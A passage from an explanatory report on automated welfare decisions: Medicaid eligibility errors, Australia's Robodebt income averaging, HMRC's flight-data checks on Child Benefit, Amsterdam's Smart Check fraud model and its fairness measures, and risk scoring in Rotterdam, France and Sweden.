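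Indiana's attempt to automate welfare eligibility illustrates the risk. The state issued a million denials in three years, 54% more than in the previous three, according to Scientific American. That total includes correct denials, so it doesn't show how many were wrong. The state cancelled its contract with IBM in 2009 after protests from the public, legislators and local governments.

Officials can sometimes reverse the effects of a software error quickly, but correcting the software can take much longer. States restored coverage to about 420,000 people within five months of CMS's letter, which would have been much harder if thousands of caseworkers had each made different mistakes. In April 2024, some states were still checking individuals by hand because they had not finished changing their systems. CMS officials told GAO that such changes take a long time, may require new contracts and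 can cause further errors. Tennessee knew for years that its notices broke the law but did not change them.

Restoring cover also does not undo the harm. Carlissa Caudill, who has severe lung disease, lost her cover for two months because Tennessee failed to recognise a disability payment that automatically qualified her. The state later backdated her cover, but by then, unable to pay, she had already avoided treatment that her doctor recommended. Fast correction depends on officials finding the error, identifying the people affected and treating the problem as urgent. In 2023 the threat of losing federal money gave states a strong reason to act.

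### Automating the new work requirements

States now have to code a complicated new rule. The One Big Beautiful Bill Act, a 2025 federal law, requires many adults on Medicaid to show that they work or do another approved activity, unless they are exempt. The requirement was due to start on 1 January 2027, but in November 2026 the federal government offered states a six-month grace period, as Landi (2026) reports in *Trump administration delays enforcement of Medicaid work requirements for six months*. States that accept it can test and improve their systems until 30 June 2027 without removing otherwise eligible people who do not meet the requirement.

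States are spending millions of dollars on eligibility systems and tools to verify people's work, according to *Medicaid Work Requirements Are Becoming an IT Challenge for States* (Governing, 2026). They are paying companies including Deloitte, which built Tennessee's system (Liss and Pradhan, 2026, *States Pay Deloitte, Others Millions To Comply With Trump Law*). Other companies also see an opportunity, and *How Shaq's Company Piggybacked Onto a $16M Medicaid Contract* (Liss, 2026) describes how one of them entered the market. In October 2026, Democratic senators who had spent a year investigating eligibility contractors urged the federal government to impose stricter rules on them (Liss and Pradhan, 2026, *Democrats Demand Tougher Standards for Companies Running Medicaid Systems*).

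Work is harder to verify from records than age or Social Security income. For example, a cleaner paid in cash may work enough hours but not appear in wage data, and someone too ill to work may have no recent medical records. If a system treats missing records as proof that a person has not met the requirement, it will remove people whom the law protects. States could look for such errors during the grace period by running invented cases like these through their systems, as Escher and Banovic did in Pennsylvania.

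## Australia and Britain: data matching in place of the legal test

The states that wrongly removed children from Medicaid mostly did so because they had misread the law or coded it badly. Australia's system was designed to use a different rule from the one in the law. From 2015 to 2019, the government calculated welfare debts from tax records covering long periods, although the law based benefits on what people earned each fortnight. In 2025, Britain's tax authority, HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), suspended Child Benefit for thousands of families because flight records suggested they had moved abroad.

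Both schemes used data matching, which compares two agencies' records on the same people to find disagreements. A disagreement is a good reason to ask questions, but it is poor proof because the other agency collected its records for a different purpose, and they may not contain the fact that the legal test depends on. A yearly tax record does not show what someone earned in the first week of March, and a passenger list does not show where a family lives. Neither scheme used predictive fraud scores like those in the tool Amsterdam tried to build for checking welfare applications.

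### How income averaging created false debts

Under Australia's Robodebt scheme, the Department of Human Services obtained a person's income figure from the tax office, spread it evenly over a period and compared the resulting fortnightly amount with the income the person had reported while claiming benefits (Justice Beach, 2026, *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*).

Suppose Hana earns A$13,000 in the first half of a year, then stops work to study and claims benefits for the second half. A year has 26 fortnights, so averaging assigns A$500 to each. Hana correctly reported no income for the 13 fortnights when she was claiming, but she appears to have hidden A$500 in every one.

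The size of the false debt depends on how the benefit falls as income rises. For the fortnights when a person claims, the two calculations are

law: debt = Σₜ [Pₜ − B(yₜ)]

averaging: debt = Σₜ [Pₜ − B(Y ÷ 26)]

where Pₜ is what the department paid in fortnight t, yₜ is what the person earned in that fortnight, Y is their income for the year, and B gives the benefit due at any level of income. The table uses an invented benefit of A$600 a fortnight that falls by 50 cents for each dollar earned above A$150. All three people earn A$13,000 in the year and report it correctly.

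| Pattern of earnings | Fortnights on benefits | Benefit due by law | Benefit due under averaging | False debt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A$1,000 a fortnight for half the year, then nothing (Hana) | 13 | A$7,800 | A$5,525 | A$2,275 |
| A$500 every fortnight | 26 | A$11,050 | A$11,050 | None |
| A$1,000 every other fortnight | 26 | A$10,075 | A$11,050 | None |

Averaging is accurate for the person with a steady income. For the person who works every other fortnight, it overstates the entitlement by A$975, so it would miss part of a real overpayment if that person had under-reported their earnings. The method therefore produces false debts for some people and is also unreliable at finding real ones.

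Uneven incomes are common among people who move in and out of work. The Conversation's *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense* quotes a recipient in almost the same position as Hana, who had worked full-time for six months before studying. It also cites official figures from 2014 showing that pay varied from one pay period to the next for about 53% of casual workers.

The department had evidence of the problem before Robodebt began. In 2014 it compared averaged debts with manual calculations and found that just over 95% of them differed, according to the Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the Robodebt Royal Commission report* (2023). Officials had used averaging before Robodebt, but seldom, and usually with the recipient's agreement and other evidence that their income was regular. With that evidence, averaging can be a legitimate way to calculate a debt.

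### How the burden of proof moved to recipients

An agency normally has to establish that a person owes money before claiming it back. Under Robodebt, the department told people that their records did not match and required them to explain why. If they did not provide enough information, it recorded a debt. It then collected the money by reducing their later benefits, taking their tax refunds or drawing on their bank accounts.

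Hana could therefore clear herself only by showing when she had earned her wages, perhaps with payslips from several years earlier. Someone who had moved house or was seriously ill might never respond, and under this scheme that could result in a debt, even though a failure to respond provides no information about what a person earned. In a 2015 pilot with 2,600 people, about 60% did not respond to the department's attempts to contact them, far more than officials had assumed.

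This arrangement also shifted the work of finding records to recipients. The Attorney-General's Department reports that officials planned to promote averaging as a way to reduce the burden on third parties, presumably the employers whom investigators would otherwise have asked for the records.

Some people also risked a penalty for failing to report a change in income. In a passage of the inquiry's report that Self-Employed Australia reproduces, the commissioner says government lawyers seem to have assumed that anyone with an averaged debt must have failed to report income. The commissioner called this "an extraordinary assumption". On that reasoning, Hana could have paid a penalty for not reporting wages she never received.

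In March 2017 a tribunal ruled that averaging alone was not enough evidence for a debt. The department did not appeal, but it kept using averaging, and calculated between 52% and 66% of debts that way over the three financial years from 2017–18.

### The A$1.7 billion savings target

The government announced the scheme in its May 2015 budget, as part of a package to prevent fraud, recover debts and improve how it assessed claims. It expected the package to save A$1.7 billion over five years, mostly by recovering overpayments from people who had declared their income incorrectly. Ministers often spoke of honest mistakes and fraud together, although the inquiry's evidence was that welfare fraud was tiny.

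The idea came from a compliance branch under pressure to process more cases. Lawyers at a second department, Social Services, advised in November 2014 that averaging "did not accord with legislation", according to the Law Society Journal. Officials told the social services minister, Scott Morrison, in a February 2015 briefing that the law would have to change. The proposal that went to a cabinet committee the next month did not mention averaging and stated that the way officials assessed income would not change.

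The inquiry found that Kathryn Campbell, who headed the Department of Human Services, knew that this wording was misleading. Campbell said her silence was an oversight, but the inquiry concluded that she stayed silent because Morrison wanted the scheme and the government could not achieve the promised savings without averaging. The inquiry also found that Morrison allowed cabinet to be misled because he did not ask why the legal problem had disappeared. He testified that officials had described averaging as an established practice, which the inquiry rejected as untrue.

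The savings target had become the working objective. An official who insisted on using real fortnightly income would have followed the law and served the stated aim of correct payments, but would have missed the target. The Robodebt inquiry had emails, briefings and sworn testimony, so its evidence about motives is much more direct than the evidence for PROGRESA and Boston's schools, where researchers had to infer the system's goal from its decisions.

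According to the Attorney-General's Department, the focus on savings also meant that stopping the scheme "was never an option", even as public criticism grew. When the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about the government, examined the scheme in 2017, the Department of Social Services first withheld its 2014 legal advice, then handed it over with a false assurance that the scheme had changed to take account of it. The Ombudsman relied on the department's statement that the scheme was lawful, and ministers then cited the Ombudsman's report to defend the scheme, which helped it survive.

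In September 2019 the Solicitor-General, the government's senior legal adviser, gave an opinion on averaging. After reading it, the government's barristers said it had no arguable defence to a recipient's pending lawsuit. The government stopped raising debts from averaging alone that November and closed the scheme in June 2020.

### The sums involved and two settlements

According to Beach, the government unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and collected about A$751 million from 381,000 of them. It first settled a class action in 2021, agreeing to pay A$112 million and stop pursuing invalid debts, according to the Human Rights Law Centre's *The Federal Court approves a $112 million settlement*. Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement* says the money was paid in 2022.

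The inquiry then published thousands of documents that the recipients' lawyers had not seen. The documents supported a more serious claim, that some officials had known the scheme was unlawful or had been recklessly indifferent to whether it was. In September 2025 the government agreed to pay another A$475 million, which Rowland, in *Robodebt Class Action Appeal Settlement*, described as the largest class action settlement in Australian history. The Federal Court approved the settlement on 23 June 2026, along with up to A$73.5 million for legal and administrative costs.

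About 125,000 people have registered for a share of the settlement, according to The New Daily's *Australia’s biggest class action settlement approved* (2026). Those who paid more than they owed can take a fixed A$1,750 without providing evidence. People who paid nothing, or who owed at least as much as the government collected, can get A$1,000 if they show that the debt harmed them. Anyone in these groups can ask for an individual assessment instead. The settlement also covers people who developed a psychiatric illness after the death of someone close to them, if a Robodebt materially contributed to that death. The inquiry had heard from the mothers of two young men who died by suicide.

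People get nothing if they answered the first letter with their own income details and the department calculated their debts from those details. Their debts did not come from averaging, although many of them will also have had to search for old payslips.

### Britain's flight records

Child Benefit goes to about 6.9 million families. With some exceptions, a claimant must be ordinarily resident in the United Kingdom. After a baby's birth, HMRC may have no contact with the family until the child turns 16, so it can keep paying for years after a family emigrates.

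The National Audit Office's *HMRC’s use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026), a report by Britain's public spending watchdog, describes how HMRC tried to find these families:

1. HMRC sent claimants' details to the Home Office, the department responsible for borders.
2. The Home Office compared them with airline passenger records and returned the names of people who seemed to have been abroad for at least 12 weeks.
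3. HMRC removed some cases, including people whose payroll tax records showed that they were still working in the UK.
4. It suspended payments to everyone left and wrote to ask for proof of residence.
5. It ended the benefit of people who did not reply or whose evidence it did not accept.

Airlines supply passenger details before departure, so the records include people who cancelled their trip. The match also used only flights, so a family that flew to France and came home by ferry seemed never to have returned, as did people who flew out of Northern Ireland and came back through the Republic. The Home Office had warned HMRC that the data could not establish residence without other evidence.

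HMRC followed that warning in its 2024 pilot, in which experienced staff checked payroll records before opening any enquiry. It opened 3,656 enquiries and judged 61% of the claims ineligible, compared with about 50% in its other Child Benefit checks. This was good evidence that the travel data could help if staff checked payroll records first.

### What changed after the pilot

The experienced staff were not available when the full scheme began in August 2025, so HMRC used temporary workers. At a workshop that May, officials had decided that the payroll check was too complicated for inexperienced staff and moved it to the end of the process, after the suspension. No senior official was responsible for approving the change, and the National Audit Office found that nobody had formally assessed its risks.

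Two other changes made matters worse. HMRC now sent people who had travelled to the European Economic Area, probably the majority, a 14-page form with 73 questions that it had not tested. The travel data covered five years instead of 12 months, so HMRC could suspend a family's benefit because of an absence that ended before the child was born. HMRC had not planned to use the longer period and noticed only after the scheme had started.

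By October, HMRC had suspended payments for 23,794 claimants. The next table gives the National Audit Office's comparison of outcomes as of April 2026. It counts every match HMRC investigated, including those it removed through payroll checks, so the pilot's share of ineligible claims is lower than 61%.

| Outcome | Pilot | First rollout |
|---|---|---|
| Matches investigated | 4,183 | 23,794 |
| Removed by the payroll check | 13% | 22% |
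| Otherwise confirmed eligible | 34% | 37% |
| Ineligible | 54% | 38% |
| Still open | 0% | 3% |

In the pilot, people the payroll check screened out never lost a payment. In the rollout, 5,327 claimants lost their payments and got them back only after HMRC reintroduced a simpler version of the check. In Northern Ireland, 744 of the 826 claimants under enquiry turned out to be eligible.

HMRC says it did not automate any of these decisions and that a member of staff made each suspension. This gave families little protection, because staff no longer first checked the payroll records that would have cleared many of them.

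### HMRC's response

Reports in the Guardian and on the news website The Detail exposed the problem, according to The Detail's *HMRC child benefit crackdown under investigation after thousands of families wrongly targeted*. Calls from claimants rose sharply in October, and HMRC acted within two to four weeks. It stopped opening enquiries, apologised, let people confirm by phone that they were eligible and backdated their payments. HMRC's chief executive, Marks (2026), told a parliamentary committee in September that HMRC accepted the watchdog's findings and would carry out all its recommendations. By late July, HMRC had confirmed about 14,400 of the claimants as eligible and 9,300 as ineligible.

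When HMRC restarted the programme in March 2026, it brought back the payroll check, added ferry and rail journeys, and excluded people in Northern Ireland who had travelled to the Republic. It now gives families a month to reply before it suspends payments. An average family has 1.7 children and receives about £40 a week at 2026–27 rates, so paying 9,300 ineligible claimants for four more weeks would cost roughly £1.5 million, compared with the £60 million HMRC says the first rollout saved. Suspending payments immediately would also withhold about £2.3 million from the 14,400 eligible families over those four weeks, more than it would withhold from the ineligible ones.

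Early results suggest that the new process selects cases better. HMRC had opened almost 4,100 new enquiries by late July and closed about 650, nearly half of which involved ineligible claims. The final share could be higher, because in the first rollout HMRC took much longer to close ineligible claims than eligible ones.

### What each scheme counted as success

The two schemes had similar measures of success, and neither measure followed the legal test.

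| | Robodebt | Child Benefit checks |
|---|---|---|
| Legal question | What did the person earn each fortnight? | Does the claimant ordinarily live in the UK? |
| Evidence from the match | Income averaged over a longer period | Planned flights |
| Result if the person did not reply | A debt | The end of the benefit |
| Main measures of success | Savings and debts recovered | Ineligible claims found and losses prevented |

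If an agency counts people who do not reply as ineligible, it can improve its figures by making it harder to reply. Suppose HMRC writes to 1,000 families, 400 of which have emigrated. If the other 600 all prove that they live in Britain, HMRC records 40% of the families as ineligible. If 100 of the 600 give up on a long form, that rate rises to 50% and the recorded savings rise by a quarter, although no more families have emigrated.

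The HMRC and National Audit Office (NAO) totals for ineligible claims do not separate people shown to live abroad from people who never replied. HMRC thinks the first rollout had a lower ineligible rate than the pilot because people could confirm their residence by phone. The NAO agrees that this probably made eligibility easier to prove. Some people who had emigrated may have kept their benefit this way, and some eligible people may have lost theirs in the pilot because the evidence was too hard to gather. Neither group can be counted from these figures.

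Australia's figures had the same weakness. About 80% of the first letters sent in the second half of 2016 ended in a debt, and critics called the remaining 20% an error rate. That rate understated the errors, because the 80% included debts that were calculated by averaging income and could also be wrong.

HMRC had no direct measure of how claimants were treated, and could not calculate how long eligible families had waited for their money. It pointed to the low number of complaints and to the £3,200 it had paid in compensation to 51 people. But HMRC compensated only people who could show financial loss or distress, and people exhausted by the first form may not have wanted to make another claim. The watchdog recommended that HMRC monitor claimants' experience alongside its results on fraud and error.

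### Real overpayments and uncertain savings

There is a good case for data matching. HMRC estimates that it overpaid £270 million of Child Benefit in 2024–25, or 2% of spending, and unreported moves abroad were one of the main causes. The travel data led it to thousands of claims that it would probably have kept paying. HMRC also argued that the alternative was to ask every family to confirm its eligibility regularly, which would put a small burden on millions of people to find the few thousand who were ineligible. Some Australians had been overpaid too, and the settlement has a separate category for people who owed at least as much as the government had collected.

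Both governments wanted to avoid manual checks because they are slow and expensive, but they still had to pay part of the cost later. The Australian department had planned for people to resolve almost all cases online, and had to hire many temporary workers to answer questions when the website failed. HMRC handled more than 22,500 calls about fewer than 24,000 enquiries.

The British scheme has probably saved money, but nobody has established how much. HMRC had expected to save £128 million in the first year, and the £60 million it reports is a gross figure. That is about £6,300 for each ineligible claim, or roughly three years of payments to an average family, so the total probably depends on how long HMRC assumes those families would have kept claiming. When the watchdog reported, HMRC had not updated its estimate of the scheme's running costs or added the cost of putting the scheme right.

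Robodebt lost money. The Attorney-General's Department says officials overestimated both the number of debts and their average size, so the scheme would never have reached its target. The New Daily puts the total cost to the government at more than A$2.4 billion. This is almost exactly the sum of the debts claimed and the two settlements, so it seems to include about A$1 billion that the government never collected and had no right to. The settlements alone cost about A$660 million, which excludes those debts, the refunds, and the costs of running and investigating the scheme.

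The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) made 57 recommendations. Several concern the point at which a savings estimate becomes a target. The Commission recommended that agencies document the assumptions behind such estimates, and that cabinet proposals include any legal advice on whether the law has to change. It also recommended that the government consider giving a public body the power to audit automated decisions.

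Savings estimates still influence the British scheme. In 2024 the government forecast that the scheme would save about £350 million over five years, but Marks now expects less. To limit the shortfall, HMRC is discussing with the Home Office whether to search a longer period of travel records, as it did by accident in 2025. This time it plans to exclude absences that ended before a family began claiming, and to avoid investigating the same people twice.

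## Amsterdam: an attempt to build a fair model for checking welfare applications

Amsterdam tried to predict which welfare applications contained errors by comparing them with cases its investigators had examined, whereas Australia and Britain matched records. The city spent years trying to make its model, Smart Check, treat different groups equally, then stopped using it after a live trial in 2023. Lighthouse Reports, a non-profit newsroom, tested the model before and after the city corrected it. *Applied and Filtered* (2026), an audit of a public employment agency, notes that such independent evaluations of systems governments have used are rare.

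### What the city wanted

A caseworker in Amsterdam looks at each new welfare application and sends suspicious ones to investigators, who can ask for bank records, summon applicants to city hall and visit their homes. More than half of these investigations find no wrongdoing, according to Harry Bodaar, a former fraud investigator who advises the city on welfare policy. Bodaar says in the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) that the city may have "wrongly harassed people" in those cases.

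*Researchworthiness*, the city's public description of Smart Check in the Algorithm Register, gives three aims: to spare people who are entitled to benefits from needless investigations, to keep others from running up debts by receiving money they must repay, and to keep welfare affordable. In internal documents, the city set more specific goals. It wanted to investigate fewer applicants, reject a higher share of those it investigated, avoid bias against vulnerable groups and outperform caseworkers. It expected to keep up to 125 people a year out of debt collection and save €2.4 million.

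Officials had good reason to worry about bias. The national government had wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of childcare benefit fraud, most of them migrants or the children of migrants, and resigned over the scandal in 2021. Amsterdam itself had used a "Fraud Scorecard" that counted education, neighbourhood, parenthood and gender as risk factors.

### Fifteen features and 3,400 past cases

Smart Check used 15 features of an application, such as the applicant's total assets, previous benefits and number of addresses on file. Its designers left out gender, nationality and age. They also tried to avoid features such as postcodes, which can reveal ethnicity indirectly.

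They chose a type of model called an explainable boosting machine. In its basic form, it adds up a separate contribution from each feature:

log(p / (1 − p)) = β + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + f₁₅(x₁₅)

Here p is the predicted probability that an application is worth investigating, β is a constant, and each f is a curve that the software fits to one feature, x. Staff can therefore see how much an applicant's assets or addresses raised the score. The model flagged an application if p was above 0.56. One employee then checked whether it was worth investigating, a second investigated it, and a third decided whether to pay the benefit.

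The software fitted the curves to 3,400 past investigations, each of which had a label showing whether the case had been worth investigating. The city wanted to know how likely any application was to contain a serious error. The training data could only show how often investigators reported a problem in the cases that caseworkers had chosen to send them:

needed: P(error | x)

available: P(investigator reports a problem | x, caseworker chose the case)

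Suppose two groups each have 1,000 applicants, and 100 in each group have made serious errors. In the first group, caseworkers refer only 50 applications for investigation, all with strong evidence against them, and investigators find errors in 30 (60%). In the second, caseworkers also act on vague suspicions. They refer 100 applications, and investigators find errors in 40 (40%). A model trained on these cases would rate the first group as riskier, although both groups make errors equally often. If investigators also judged the same paperwork more harshly in the second group, its recorded error rate would rise. Biased selection can therefore lower a group's scores while biased judgement raises them, and nobody can tell from the labels alone how large either effect is.

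The city admitted that its labelling was open to subjective interpretation. Even with an explainable model, staff can see that having several addresses raised a score, but not whether this is because people with several addresses make more errors or because past investigators distrusted them.

The training cases were also unusual as a group. Investigators had labelled more than half of them worth investigating, while caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of people. If half of the training cases but only 7% of real applications were worth investigating, and the two sets were otherwise alike, a score of 0.56 would correspond to about a 9% chance that a real application was worth investigating.

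### Four measures of equal treatment

The city's aim of treating groups equally could mean several things. The table uses Lighthouse Reports' figures for the original model. "Wrongly flagged" means the model flagged an application that did not warrant investigation.

| Measure | Calculation | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagging rate | Flagged ÷ all applicants | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| False positive share | Wrongly flagged ÷ all applicants | 13.7% | 17.7% |
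| False positive rate | Wrongly flagged ÷ applicants who did not warrant investigation | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| False discovery rate | Wrongly flagged ÷ all flagged applicants | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The model looks biased against non-Dutch applicants on every measure except the false discovery rate. When it flagged someone, it was more likely to be wrong if that person was Dutch.

Amsterdam chose to equalise the false positive share, because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly across groups. It rejected the false discovery rate as too narrowly concerned with the model's efficiency. This is a reasonable reading of the stated aim, but it can leave innocent people in different groups facing different risks. The false positive rate equals

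false positive share ÷ (1 − r)

where r is the share of a group recorded as worth investigating. The figures in the table imply that r was about 47% for Dutch applicants and 60% for non-Dutch ones. Suppose the city had brought the false positive share to 14% in both groups. Of every 100 Dutch applicants, 53 did not warrant investigation, and the model would have wrongly flagged 14 of them, or 26%. Of every 100 non-Dutch applicants, only 40 did not warrant investigation, so 14 would be 35%.

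The other three measures can be equal at the same time. If the model flagged 35% of each group and was wrong about 40% of those it flagged, both groups would have a false positive share of 14%. But the model would catch 21 of the 47 Dutch applicants worth investigating (45%) and 21 of the 60 non-Dutch ones (35%).

Groups cannot be equal on all four measures if their recorded rates differ and the model wrongly flags anyone, but a more accurate model could narrow several gaps at once. Lighthouse Reports therefore overstates the conflict when it compares the problem to whack-a-mole, in which reducing bias on one measure always increases it on another. The recorded rates may also be wrong. If investigators were too quick to find fault with non-Dutch applicants, part of the difference between 47% and 60% came from the investigators' judgement, and none of the four measures would reveal it.

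### The first test and the correction

The city first ran the model on applications made between April 2021 and March 2022. Experts then re-examined the applications it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. Non-Dutch applicants were about 30% more likely than Dutch applicants to be wrongly flagged. People with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely to be wrongly flagged as those with a Western one, and men were 14% more likely than women.

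The city also measured its caseworkers' errors, which agencies rarely do before they introduce a model. The caseworkers were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals, so the model's bias was not simply a copy of the bias in their current decisions. Overall, the model was more biased against vulnerable groups than the caseworkers were.

To correct the model, the data scientists changed how much each past case counted in training. For example, the training data might contain 100 people with a Western nationality, 40 of them labelled worth investigating, and 100 with a non-Western nationality, 60 of them labelled that way. If each Western case with that label gets a weight of 1.25 and each one without it gets 0.83, the labelled cases count as 50 out of 100. Reversing the weights for the non-Western cases brings their total to 50 as well. The weighted data then contain no overall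 link between nationality and the label, so the model is less likely to use other features as stand-ins for nationality. The labels themselves stay the same, including any that investigators got wrong.

The correction made the false positive share, the city's chosen measure, almost the same for people with Western and non-Western nationalities. In internal tests, the model also appeared to be 20% more accurate than caseworkers at finding applications that deserved a closer look.

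But the gap in the false discovery rate grew substantially. Full-time parents had already been more likely than other people to be wrongly flagged, and that gap grew too. The city had not checked whether the model treated parents differently.

Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, had warned officials that the model could treat a group fairly overall and still discriminate against some of its members. For example, it could wrongly flag 10% of migrants and 10% of everyone else, but 15% of migrant women and 5% of migrant men. A city can check more combinations of traits, but fewer people fit each one, which makes any bias harder to detect.

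### The live pilot

In spring 2023 the city published its description of the model, saying that Smart Check treated groups more equally than the existing process on almost all sensitive characteristics and judged applications better than staff did. The city then piloted the model on nearly 1,600 new applications. The pilot ran from April to July 2023 according to the Algorithm Register, but from June to August according to Lighthouse Reports.

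The model flagged more people than caseworkers had, although the city had built it to flag fewer. The applications it flagged were hardly more likely to deserve investigation than those caseworkers had picked. The bias also returned, but against different groups.

| Who was doing the screening | Nationality more often wrongly flagged | Sex more often wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Caseworkers | Dutch | Women |
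| Original model, test | Non-Dutch, by about 30% | Men, by 14% |
| Corrected model, test | Little difference | Men |
| Corrected model, pilot | Dutch | Women, by 22% |

The extra investigations are easier to explain than the bias. Lighthouse Reports thinks the cutoff of 0.56 was too low, as one would expect with a model trained mostly on cases worth investigating. The city could have reduced the number of investigations by raising the cutoff, but this would not necessarily have made the model better than caseworkers at choosing whom to investigate.

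Nobody has fully explained why the bias changed direction. The data scientists chose the weights using older cases, and the 2023 applicants may have been different. Chance may also have contributed. Suppose half of the 1,600 applicants were women, and the model wrongly flagged 10% of the men and 12.2% of the women, a relative gap of 22%. If the model treated both sexes alike, a gap at least that large would still appear in about one pilot in six. If the model wrongly flagged twice as many people, with the same relative gap, chance would be a much weaker explanation.

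The project's managers wanted about 12 more months to refine the model, but in November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the official in charge of social affairs, stopped the pilot. He later said it would have been very difficult to justify an algorithm that "contained enormous bias". The city estimates it spent about €500,000 on the project, plus €35,000 on a contract with the consulting firm Deloitte.

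Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* explains that privacy law prevented the city from giving journalists individual applicants' data, so its reporters sent their tests to city officials, who ran them on the real data and returned the totals. The city could not reproduce its original split between training and test data, and its new figures for the corrected model differed from those in its bias report. Lighthouse Reports says the results were substantively the same and that it saw no sign of manipulation.

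### The council that wanted the experiment stopped

The city's data protection officer, the Amsterdam Personal Data Commission and Deloitte all approved the project. The Participation Council, a 15-member advisory body that includes benefit recipients and their advocates, did not approve it. The council met officials several times from autumn 2021 and persuaded them to use fewer features and leave out age. In March 2022 it wrote that the experiment "affects the fundamental rights of citizens and should be discontinued", but the city went ahead. In a notice in *Slimme Check*, Goelzer (2024) credits the council with "valuable input" on the algorithm's design and use, but does not mention that it had asked the city to stop.

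The council's main argument was that a model was disproportionate when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. False alarms are common when fraud is rare. If 30 of every 1,000 applicants commit fraud, and a model flags 70% of them and 10% of everyone else, it flags 21 fraudulent applications and 97 others. However, Smart Check screened for errors in general, not only fraud. Caseworkers looking for fraud face the same problem, so the argument supports investigating fewer people as much as it supports avoiding algorithms.

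Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, thought the council would never have approved the project because its members were too afraid of another scandal. Anke van der Vliet, a longtime member, said the risk of discrimination was "precisely one of the reasons" for opposing the pilot. She also said the existing process was discriminatory.

By stopping the pilot, Amsterdam went back to a process that its own analysis had found biased against women and Dutch nationals. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who worked on the model, called this "a bit like no decision". Jiahao Chen, an ethical-AI consultant, asked why people hold AI to a higher standard than human staff, whose bias nobody had systematically tried to correct. The city has postponed a promised report on caseworkers' biases several times.

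The City of Amsterdam's *Afdoening motie 780 van het lid Veldhuyzen van de Lijst Ahmadi-Veldhuyzen*, a 2024 letter to councillors, describes a more promising plan to add random checks to those that staff make because something looks suspicious. If investigators apply the same standard to both, the random cases should show how often each group makes errors and whether caseworkers suspect some groups too readily. They would also give any future model better training data. But random checks would not remove bias from the investigators' judgement, and they would mean investigating some people without grounds for suspicion, which Smart Check was supposed to reduce.

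### Whether the city chose the wrong purpose

De Zwart thinks the main error was deciding to predict wrongdoing at all. He questions whether a government may use records of past behaviour to judge what people will do, and he asked why the city did not build an algorithm to find people who are entitled to welfare but have not applied. Van der Vliet and other advocates wanted the city to deal with the rising cost of living, the paperwork recipients have to provide and officials' distrust of them.

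The two uses de Zwart compares differ greatly in how much harm a mistake does. A person whom Smart Check wrongly flags may have to hand over bank statements or let an investigator into their home, while someone who wrongly receives a letter about a benefit may fill in an unnecessary form. Escher and Banovic made a similar argument about Pennsylvania's benefits website. A model used to find unclaimed benefits could still miss some groups more than others, but its mistakes would do less harm.

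Amsterdam could not stop checking applications. A city spokesperson said national welfare law "creates distrust and obliges municipalities to punish". Since staff have to select some applications for investigation, a model that selected fewer, and chose them more accurately, would have helped both recipients and the city. Smart Check did not do this in its pilot, but one failed pilot does not rule out that another model could.

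De Zwart's objection would have applied even to a model that was accurate and fair on all four measures, because it would still have been a tool for choosing whom to suspect. Elisabeth IJmker, a Green Party councillor, complained that the city had told the elected council about the project only in the month the pilot was due to begin, after years of work. She thought politicians should have discussed what kind of profiling was justified and what counted as bias. Those questions come before any choice of fairness measure, and the data scientists had been answering them in practice since 2019.

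Elissa Redmiles, a computer scientist at Georgetown University, argues that the people a system affects should have more say in it because such systems only work "when people buy into them". Consultation alone may not win their support. The Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged?* reports on a study in which even a right of appeal only slightly increased benefit recipients' trust in AI decisions.

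### Rotterdam, France and Sweden

Rotterdam used a much more intrusive model to choose which existing recipients to re-examine. Lighthouse Reports found that it scored people on factors including their mental health history, relationships and languages. From 2018 the city investigated thousands of people with high scores, and hundreds lost their benefits, according to Lighthouse Reports' *Inside a Fraud Prediction Algorithm*. The newsroom's 2023 investigation found bias against women, parents and people who were not native Dutch speakers. The city said it had never run code to test for such bias.

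Rotterdam had stopped using the model by then. The Algorithm Register's *Re-examining benefit recipients* lists it as in use from January 2017 to February 2022. Rotterdam's audit office published a highly critical report on the city's algorithms in 2021 and a much milder one later, according to Gemeente.nu's *Gemeenten worstelen met ethische risico's AI deel 2*.

France still uses predictive scoring. Its family benefits agency, CNAF, says it began using a new version of its risk model in January 2026. Local offices choose most cases for checking by risk, using either inconsistencies in a person's file or the model's score (CNAF, 2026).

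Campaigners are challenging the scoring at the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court. La Quadrature du Net, one of the groups bringing the case, reports in *CNAF's discriminatory scoring algorithm* (2026) that the agency published the current model's source code on 15 January 2026 and that an internal CNAF study from 2025 recognised discriminatory effects. The claimants expected a public hearing in spring 2026, according to SAF's *Algorithme discriminatoire de notation de la CNAF* (2026). Minutes published by the CNAF (2025) show that participants in an ethics committee meeting had already warned the agency that it would find it hard to avoid a debate about replacing targeted checks with random ones.

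Sweden's social insurance agency has withdrawn its model. Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper Svenska Dagbladet published an investigation of it in November 2024, and the data protection authority, IMY, became involved in June 2025, according to Computer Weekly's *Swedish welfare authority suspends 'discriminatory' AI model*. IMY (2025) closed the case on 18 November 2025 without ruling on whether the model was lawful, because the agency had stopped using it and had no current plans to bring it back. Sweden has not given up on risk selection. According to a government answer published by the Riksdag, Sweden's parliament, the law now expressly supports using personal data to select cases for checking, and staff always review a flagged case by hand before deciding it.

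In June 2026 Amnesty International called for a ban on government risk-profiling algorithms and asked agencies to stop using them immediately (van Trigt, 2026, *Amnesty International*). A ban would prevent biased scores but not biased decisions by staff. In October 2026 Dutch media revealed that the fraud unit of UWV, a national benefits agency, fined people with non-Dutch surnames more often and more harshly than others. *Minister seeks inquiry into benefit fines for non-Dutch surnames* (Gore-Langton, 2026) reports that the agency's board had had the internal analysis since December. The social affairs minister has asked for a thorough investigation.

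## US food aid: what happens when states are judged on payment errors

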